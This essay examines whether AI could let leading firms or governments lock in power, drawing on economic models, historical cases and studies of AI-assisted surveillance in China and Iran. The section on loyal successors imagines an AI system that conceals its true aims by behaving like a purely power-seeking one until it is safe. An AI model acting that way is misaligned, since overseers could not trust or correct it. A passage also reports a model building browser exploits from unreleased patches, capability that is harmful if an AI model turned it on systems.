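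Followers may not need to catch up completely to threaten the leader. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A model half a year behind the frontier could still do serious damage to a leader whose computer security lagged behind its models' abilities.

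Some followers may be copying the leaders through distillation, which means training a new model on a better model's answers. This doesn't require access to the better model's weights. Americans often accuse Chinese companies of it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, says that three US security agencies moved against distillation in the months before October and that Anthropic strengthened its defences. Moonshot still improved its model, and credits its own designs for the improvement. This is some evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend on distillation, but it doesn't rule out earlier copying.

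Theft would be quicker, since anyone who stole a model's weights and had enough computers to run it would wipe out the leader's advantage in that model overnight. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. The Americans did not use their monopoly to take over the world, partly because they had few bombs at first and partly because most of them didn't want to. MacAskill's argument holds only if the next leader has both the means and the desire to take over.

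Physical limits would slow the conversion of research into power. AI might design a new weapon in a day, but building and testing it could still take years, just as consultation delays a law that AI has drafted. These limits would reduce the value of a lead in software but protect countries that already have the factories and computers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If China's annual additions grew at that rate and America's stayed constant, China would need about 26 months to match them.

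Weaker powers can also join forces or act before the leader becomes too strong to challenge. A country that expected its rival to be unbeatable in a year would have a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres now, which is another instance of the commitment problem. China's and Russia's nuclear weapons would still work if their AI were seven months behind. A company's own government can also restrain it. The NSA got three American developers to pause their cryptography research just by asking.

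These obstacles make it unlikely that a company will gain a decisive lead over everyone else on its own. They would hinder the United States as a whole less, because it has all the frontier models and most of the computers. MacAskill's conclusion is about countries and coalitions, so the rapid turnover among companies is only weak evidence against it. The nuclear deterrent is stronger evidence, at least until someone uses AI to find a reliable defence against nuclear weapons.

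### When headquarters can know everything

Even without a race to a decisive lead, competition could also reduce the number of competitors if AI gave large organisations an advantage over small ones. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of people on the spot and nobody can collect it. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a late delivery. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that even a headquarters with all the information could not have processed it.

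AI weakens both limits. It can turn local habits and skills into data that a company can copy, and it can analyse far more data than a human manager can. To work out when control should move to the centre, the two economists model a headquarters and N local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination from the centre multiplies the value of a manager's effort, α the share of that value a manager could get alone, and K the number of cafés the headquarters can keep track of. If the local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to produce more when

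λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten similar cafés, α is 0.5, and coordination doubles the value of a manager's effort, so λ is 2. If headquarters can follow only five cafés, the right-hand side is about 3.2 and the condition fails. If AI lets it follow all ten, the right-hand side falls to about 1.6, the condition holds, and central ownership is better. But if the managers can't pass on their knowledge, they should own the cafés however large λ is, because ownership gives them a reason to keep learning about their customers.

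Something similar happened in American retail well before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987 and decided centrally what each would stock. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say this evidence is consistent with their theory, but it falls short of a test because cheap imports and suburban roads also helped the big chains.

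Several forces could work against centralized decision-making. Some knowledge may be too rare or too physical for machines to learn. Even an economy run entirely by AI would need to make some decisions locally where signals take too long to arrive, as with a rover on Mars. The law may require a human judge or doctor to decide, and people may want one even when it doesn't. AI can also give local businesses knowledge they once got from headquarters, so a café owner with a good AI adviser might no longer need a head office to tell her what sells.

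As a qualification, they expect local control to do better in turbulent times, when someone has to react to events before the centre understands them. If AI brings a long period of upheaval, small organisations may stay competitive until it ends. Centralisation would come afterwards, when there was less change to react to.

Fewer, larger firms would probably mean fewer centres of political power too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that concentrated industries can lobby more effectively, and that companies whose AI systems search and summarise the news could become gatekeepers of public debate. A government that wanted to stop new rivals from emerging would also have fewer companies to win over.

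### Whether military competition could end

In the longer run, the argument depends on competition between societies. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most other causes of change, including ageing, natural disasters and a ruler's inability to see what people are doing. He considers competition the least likely to go away, because a government with perfect control at home can still lose a war.

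He suggests three ways military competition might end anyway. The first society to develop very advanced AI might become strong enough to absorb the rest. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy, perhaps with enforceable commitments. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He adds that even if attacks remained possible, powers might avoid them for fear of starting a larger war.

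History gives some reason to doubt that an agreed division would last. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe by treaty, but England, France and the Netherlands, which had not signed, later took colonies wherever they could. AI could hold the signatories to a treaty, but the treaty would also have to cover everyone capable of becoming a great power, including rebels and colonies that did not exist when it was signed. The argument that defence would be easy depends on weapons that nobody has invented, so it's hard to assign it a probability.

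Hanson thinks competition will continue. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he argues that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. Either a lasting power with fixed values might take over the world, or many independent groups might compete for so long that the values that spread best become the most common. Hanson considers the takeover unlikely and expects the competitive process to take a long time.

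Hanson therefore objects to some of MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill wants a "long reflection", a safe period of perhaps centuries in which people debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He has also suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson's warning that a strong central authority might itself cause lock-in was aimed at these proposals. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. He suspects that people favour these controls because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

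He may be right about the danger, but he gives little reason to think competition would be slow. If AI systems can copy themselves in minutes and rewrite their own code, selection among them could do in a decade what took biological evolution far longer.

### The cost of loyal successors

Whether values keep changing may depend on how hard it is to build a loyal successor. On the face of it, competition needn't affect values. A patient AI system that cared only about art could spend a century building factories and weapons if it had to do so to survive, then turn to art once it was safe. Until then, it would behave just like a system that valued factories for their own sake, so competition would not favour either.

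But the patient system has to check that each improved version of itself still cares about art, and this takes time. A developer that doesn't mind what its systems value, as long as they are powerful, can skip the checks. Suppose two developers start with equally capable systems and can each double that capability in a month of work, but one spends a quarter of its time on checks. After a year it has managed nine doublings and its rival twelve, so the rival's systems are eight times as capable.

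Carelessness is also risky, because the developer may lose control of what it builds, as empires have lost colonies. Britain lost its American colonies in 1783, but they carried the English language and common law across a continent. Had Britain controlled them more tightly, they might have stayed small. On this reasoning, competition favours a moderate degree of loyalty over either extreme. The best degree is probably lower where there is plenty of unclaimed territory or technology, because whoever moves fastest takes it, and higher once everything has an owner.

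This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to lock in a set of values while rivals are still competing. It would largely disappear if checking became easy, which is the goal of interpretability research. It would also matter less under a single dominant power, but that power's departments would still compete for budgets and staff. Suppressing all of that competition might leave the power unable to correct its mistakes.

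Culture may be harder to control than AI systems. No large civilisation has had much central control over what its people valued. The Soviet government ran the schools, newspapers and publishers for about seventy years, and many of its citizens still wanted jeans and rock music. Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, the owners could change their minds, and their fashions and religions could keep spreading in ways that nobody planned. Some parts of such a world might become permanent while others kept changing. But a society that could design its new members, as MacAskill imagines, would not have to persuade people born with minds of their own, as past governments did.

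Delaying AI for a long time to make it safer could have a mixed effect on institutional change. A century of extra alignment research would give people better tools for keeping values fixed, which would make lock-in somewhat more likely. The delay might also require a worldwide authority to enforce it, and that authority could decay or become permanent.

### Fast change towards one result

Competition can replace institutions quickly and still make them more alike. By the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The survivors had mostly adopted the same institutions, including standing armies and professional tax collectors. Poland's nobles kept a rule that let a single member of parliament block any law. By the time they abolished it in 1791, neighbouring states had already taken part of the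 country, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. Change was constant over those centuries, but a well-informed observer might have guessed its direction.

Karnofsky calls this kind of future "predictable competitive dynamics". He distinguishes it from one in which governments lock in whatever they choose, and from "true dynamism", in which events stay unpredictable. In the competitive future, most of the galaxy might belong to the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings, who do little except gather resources. He thinks Hanson's criticism implies a similar future, in which the population grows until everyone has to work constantly to survive.

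Faster change would bring such a result sooner. Suppose one form of government has 1% of the world's resources, all the others have 99%, and the ratio between them shifts by 2% a year in favour of the first. That form would reach 99% in about 460 years, or about 46 if AI made everything happen ten times as fast. In those decades nearly every country would change its form of government, so the breakdown rate would be very high, consistent with the acceleration argument. But the range of likely outcomes would shrink. If it had been unclear beforehand which form would win, the event that settled this would count as lock-in, even though no ruler had planned it and no AI system enforced it.

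Competition doesn't always produce a single, predictable winner, because the best strategy often depends on what everyone else is doing, and early accidents can last. For example, the human eye, unlike the octopus's, has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the retina and have to pass through it to reach the brain. Vertebrates have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years without losing this flaw, since every small step towards a better design would have made the eye worse. Some features of the first successful AI-run institutions could persist in the same way, and it would be very hard to predict which ones.

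Karnofsky thinks true dynamism might need deliberate measures to enforce some diversity and even randomness. Competition law already protects diversity on a small scale by stopping one firm from buying all its rivals. A society that wanted its other institutions to keep changing would need a lasting institution to protect competition.

AI developers have been converging. After Claude Code succeeded, OpenAI released a series of programming models and put its president in charge of overhauling its products. By April 2026, its coding tool, Codex, had closed much of the gap with Claude Code. The companies have since taken turns in the lead while selling increasingly similar products to the same customers.

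## Camera surveillance in China and Iran

If the lower-bound argument is right, governments with AI enforcers should outlast those without them. No government has yet handed its policing over to AI, but many have bought facial recognition cameras. Chinese police use the technology to control unrest, and Iran has used it to catch women who break the dress code. Both countries have had it long enough for researchers to study whether it helps rulers stay in power.

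### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the founding study, compared 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. Software had extracted the episodes from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands for things like aid or a change of policy, and threats of actions like a boycott. The contracts included 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

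Local security agencies bought more of this AI after unrest. Most of the increase came in the quarter following the unrest, with little sign of a rise beforehand, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. To get round this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder, rain and air pressure helped predict whether a given place would have unrest too. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more AI.

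A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where the police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the software, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI that schools, hospitals and public banks had bought, so the result doesn't just reflect local governments that like new technology.

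This means that AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, not that it prevented a quarter of all unrest. In average weather, extra AI made almost no difference. The estimate is also imprecise. With all the study's controls it is 28%, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2% to 54%. Police AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so places that bought a lot may also have tightened control in other ways. Past unrest and police hiring don't explain the result, but neither measure would capture the use of paid informers, for example.

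The contracts also helped the firms that won them. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some were for shops and other private customers. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and his co-authors describe a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the sales pay for better AI, and better AI helps to suppress unrest, though they say they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In this cycle the state's demand for surveillance encourages innovation, whereas economists have usually expected autocracies to stifle it, because inventors fear that the state will take what they build and rulers fear that new technology will weaken their power.

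### Fewer protests and longer-lived regimes

A study of one country under one ruling party can't show whether surveillance prolongs a regime. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), a working paper for the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project, compared dictatorships around the world using experts' ratings of how far each government censored, monitored or shut down social media and the internet. The ratings leave out street cameras, so the results are only indirect evidence about facial recognition.

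When a dictatorship's rating rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest in a given year fell from 58% to about 53%. It also tended to use more torture and political killing. The three political scientists think this is because surveillance helps the police identify whom to seize, which makes violence more precise and less likely to provoke a backlash.

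But the same increase had no detectable effect on a regime's chance of collapse. Highly rated regimes collapsed less often than others, by about 1.3 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. Only 41 regimes in the sample collapsed between 2001 and 2017, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The average risk of collapse was about 3.7% a year, almost the same as for national constitutions. Cutting it by 1.3 points, to 2.4%, would raise the median life of a dictatorship from 19 years to 29.

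Most dictatorships don't fall to protesters, which is one reason to doubt so large an effect. Protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, elections about as many, and coups 9%. The table shows how much longer a typical dictatorship would last if surveillance prevented some of these endings and changed nothing else.

| Endings that surveillance prevents | Risk of collapse per year | Median life |
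|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 19 years |
| A quarter of those caused by protest | 3.5% | 20 years |
| All of those caused by protest | 2.8% | 24 years |
| All of those caused by protest or elections | 2.0% | 35 years |

The last row may be the fairer upper limit on what control of the streets could achieve, because many of the elections took place amid mass protests. Even so, preventing every fall from protest would lengthen the life of dictatorships only if AI multiplied the number of dangerous shocks by less than 1.3. To offset a larger increase, surveillance would also have to stop plots by regime insiders.

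Dictatorships have been lasting longer. Frantz and her co-authors found that the typical one governed for about a decade between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since. That fits the lower-bound argument, but the biggest change over the same period was the decline in coups, which had ended about a third of the regimes that fell before 2000. Censoring citizens' social media doesn't obviously explain why generals stopped seizing power. A high rating also didn't guarantee a regime's survival. Tunisia's had the third-highest average rating of some 90 dictatorships, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters overthrew it in 2011.

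Suppressing protest also deprives a ruler of information, and a ruler who silences everyone needs another way to find out who is angry. China's censors often leave complaints about local corruption online because these posts help the central government monitor its own officials.

### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't predict who will cause trouble without making serious errors. Such a system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police will act. The police will harass innocent people and make new enemies if the threshold is low, and miss real opponents if it is high. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that better models will not remove it.

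False alarms can far outnumber correct ones, as in the search for stolen code described earlier, and here the targets are much rarer. In a city of a million people with ten real threats to the government, a test that is 99% accurate for both threats and innocent people would catch 9.9 of the ten on average. It would also wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags would be a threat.

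The police can raise the threshold to flag fewer people. The table shows the result for this test and for a weaker one that is 90% accurate when both kinds of error count equally. Both results assume that the scores of threats and innocent people follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught by the stronger test | Threats caught by the weaker test |
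|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.0 of 10 | 9.0 of 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

With the stronger test, the police could catch eight of the ten while troubling only a hundred innocent people, which most dictators would accept. With the weaker test, they would catch about one of the ten. So the dilemma is severe only if the test is fairly poor, as a test for future dissidents probably would be. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but they think it is far less reliable at picking suspects out of a whole population.

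The police can also check again before they arrest anyone. If its errors were independent of the first test's, a second test with the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 innocent people to 100 and still leave 9.8 of the threats. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a dissident's harmless brother, who calls the same numbers and visits the same flat, may look suspicious to every test. If a tenth of the innocent people flagged are like him, nearly 1,100 will remain after the second test.

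Even checking by hand would be manageable. If an officer needs two hours to read each file, ten officers could read 10,000 files in a year. A system that flagged 10,000 new people every day would need about 3,650 officers. By comparison, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens, according to a figure quoted in Frantz et al., or about 15,000 for a city of a million. AI could also do much of the reading. People don't resent a check they never hear about, so the political damage depends on what happens to them during it, such as whether they spend a night in a cell.

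### What better models could fix

Part of the dilemma is mathematical, and more computing power can't remove that part. As long as some innocent people score higher than some real threats, moving the alert threshold can only trade missed threats for false alerts, or the reverse. If only ten people in a million are threats, most alerts will be false unless the system wrongly flags fewer than about ten innocent people in a million.

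But mathematics doesn't limit how accurate the test can become. A regime needs to catch only enough of its opponents to survive, so it doesn't need the perfect police state that Anastasopoulos and Lian correctly call "mathematically out of reach". The firmer limit is how much can be learned from a person's data. If someone joins a protest next month because of a fire that hasn't happened yet, there is no trace of that decision in today's data.

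Their other reasons concern how people behave. Citizens learn what the software looks for and avoid it by using code words or leaving their phones at home. Officials have reason to hide unrest because Beijing will punish them for it, and surveillance companies exaggerate how well their systems work. Some of the data used to train a model is therefore false.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how the Chinese state and private companies both now rely on powerful AI systems for censorship. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who tested AI on Chinese censorship data. The AI became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased, because frightened people reveal less. Accuracy dropped most during crises, when people say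 what they really think and the government most needs to know who is dangerous. Adding more data didn't easily solve the problem.

This limit may be partly due to the technology of the time. Yang's study predates today's models, which can often work out a new euphemism from its context without thousands of labelled examples. Members of a movement can make it harder to watch by leaving their phones at home, but this also makes it harder to organise.

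Autocrats' opponents can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, finds that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because no court or parliament restrains them. In a discussion Truex published as *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, said she expects AI to resemble social media, which sometimes helped protesters and sometimes governments, depending on who used it better.

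### China's health codes

During the pandemic, the Chinese authorities gave people a health code on their phones. A green code let its owner travel and enter public places, while a red one could confine them to their home. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the codes as a trial of government by threshold. The system flagged people broadly, and those who thought their code was wrong had no workable way to appeal. Some people had to quarantine because of errors in phone-location data.

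In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' accounts. When depositors tried to travel there to protest, their Covid health codes turned red, reportedly because local officials had changed them. This damaged trust in the codes, but it is a poor example of the calibration dilemma because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop and didn't need to predict anything. The tactic worked only for a while, since depositors held another protest in July, which ended in violence.

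That October someone hung banners from a bridge in Beijing that attacked the government's controls and called Xi Jinping a dictator. In November crowds in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a censor to detect. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of pandemic rules. It then detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

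It is unclear how much the protests contributed to the change, because lockdowns were also damaging the economy and exhausting local governments. The Communist Party, which has ruled since 1949, dropped the strict controls after less than three years but kept its power. Like the rulers described earlier who rewrite laws to stay in office, it may have survived partly because it could change course so fast.

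Cameras may deter future protests more than they help stop current ones. Suppose 10,000 people protest and the police can arrest 200 a day. Each protester has only a 2% chance of being arrested that day, which is why large crowds feel safe. But if cameras have recorded every face, the police can keep making arrests, and after 50 days they could have arrested everyone. People who know this may stay home next time, which would fit the results in *AI-tocracy*.

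### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

Iran's government faced months of protest after Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested over her headscarf, died in police custody in September 2022. It responded by installing AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Police sent warnings by text message and impounded cars. The cameras could identify an uncovered driver in a second, but people still had to take her car away. Many women kept defying the rule.

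In January 2026 protests spread to all 31 of Iran's provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe them as the largest since the 1979 revolution, with millions in the streets. They write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, rather than through technology.

The number of deaths is disputed. Iran's government put it at 3,117. HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 by mid-February. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand".

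The uprising is strong evidence that cameras don't make a regime safe from revolt, but weaker evidence about how much they help. Iran had used its cameras mainly to enforce headscarf rules, not to find people planning protests. It was also among the most digitally repressive dictatorships in the V-Dem study, yet it had faced protests every year since 2000, and nobody can say how many more there would have been without surveillance.

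### Who makes the arrest

On any of these counts, the Iranian government needed many people who were willing to shoot. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that autocrats in general depend on people to enforce their orders. Lian accepts that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but says that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out a ruler's orders can still shirk, defect or disobey. In the delivery business, the "last mile" is the final stretch to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive.

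If the police detect half of all offences and act on 40% of those they detect, they punish 20% of offences. Raising detection to 95% raises the share punished to 38%. Even perfect detection can't raise it above 40%, and the same officers would have twice as much work.

East Germany is the classic case of a regime that knew about a protest in advance and didn't stop it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had expected the march, and thousands of armed men were waiting, but they let it pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Iran in 2026, by contrast, enough of the security forces obeyed orders. Even with good surveillance, a regime may fail because its forces don't act, and the ruler can't learn from surveillance whether they will.

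The problem is smaller when the punishment is digital. Nobody needs to arrest a traveller whose ticket won't open the barrier, and a few officials with access to a database could stop the Henan depositors from boarding trains. Frantz and her co-authors expected China's "smart cities" to give the government similar control over bus passes, passports, jobs and schooling. Lian's argument therefore applies mainly to crowds and to people willing to give up whatever the state can cut off.

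### Watching the enforcers

A ruler could also use AI to keep the enforcers loyal. Officials have often restrained would-be autocrats by stalling, leaking information or refusing orders. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) warns that AI surveillance will be used to identify and remove such officials unless democracies create new legal protections.

False alarms are much less of a problem when a ruler screens officers, because disloyalty is more common among officers than serious threats are among citizens. Suppose 500 of 10,000 officers would refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A 99% accurate test would flag 495 of them and 95 of the 9,500 loyal officers, so 84% of its alerts would be correct. The test might still fail to predict what happens when the order is given, since many officers decide what to do by watching their colleagues. An officer who would have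 fired if everyone else did may refuse once a few others do, and no test of him alone could have predicted that.

Officials can also resist being watched. Gunitsky (2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, which summarises an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier. The system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The central government had good reason to want such a system, but it depended on the people whose corruption the system exposed.

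### Replacing the enforcers

Machines could take over the work entirely. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the UAE announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters don't exist. An invented presenter will never protest on air, as a human employee of Russian state television did in 2022 by walking onto the main evening news with an anti-war sign.

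These are mostly plans, and they concern offices and studios. Controlling a crowd is physical work, and no government appears to have machines that could replace its riot police. But this is a limit of present technology. Machines could in principle make arrests, and the aligned AGI in the plan for an AI-enforced constitution would remove the need for people to do the physical work of enforcement.

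Until then, Gunitsky and Schneier argue, a ruler who replaces his henchmen with machines will depend on the engineers who maintain them. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer could delay a warning or disable a camera system during a coup, and the ruler might not understand the system well enough to notice. Russia already treats such people carefully. After many technology workers left in 2022, it offered cheaper mortgages and exemption from military service to those who stayed.

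A small group is easier to pay and watch than an army, but each member can do more damage. Suppose any one of ten engineers could disable the system, and each has a 1% chance of turning against the ruler in a given year. The chance that at least one does is almost 10% a year, well above the ordinary risk of collapse for a dictatorship. If the system required two engineers to approve every change, at least two would have to turn in the same year, and the risk would fall to about 0.4%. This holds only if they decide independently, and engineers who work side by side can conspire. AI that maintained itself could make the engineers unnecessary. Gunitsky does not expect this soon, but he mentions a prominent AI researcher who does.

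Many autocrats will also have to rent their AI from abroad. Gunitsky points out that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi, which gives the American government some power over it. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler can avoid this risk by downloading an open-weight model, though it will be some months behind. Facial recognition can run on even older technology, which Chinese firms were already exporting before 2020. A government that has the software and the computers to run it can use it to make arrests without a foreign supplier's approval.
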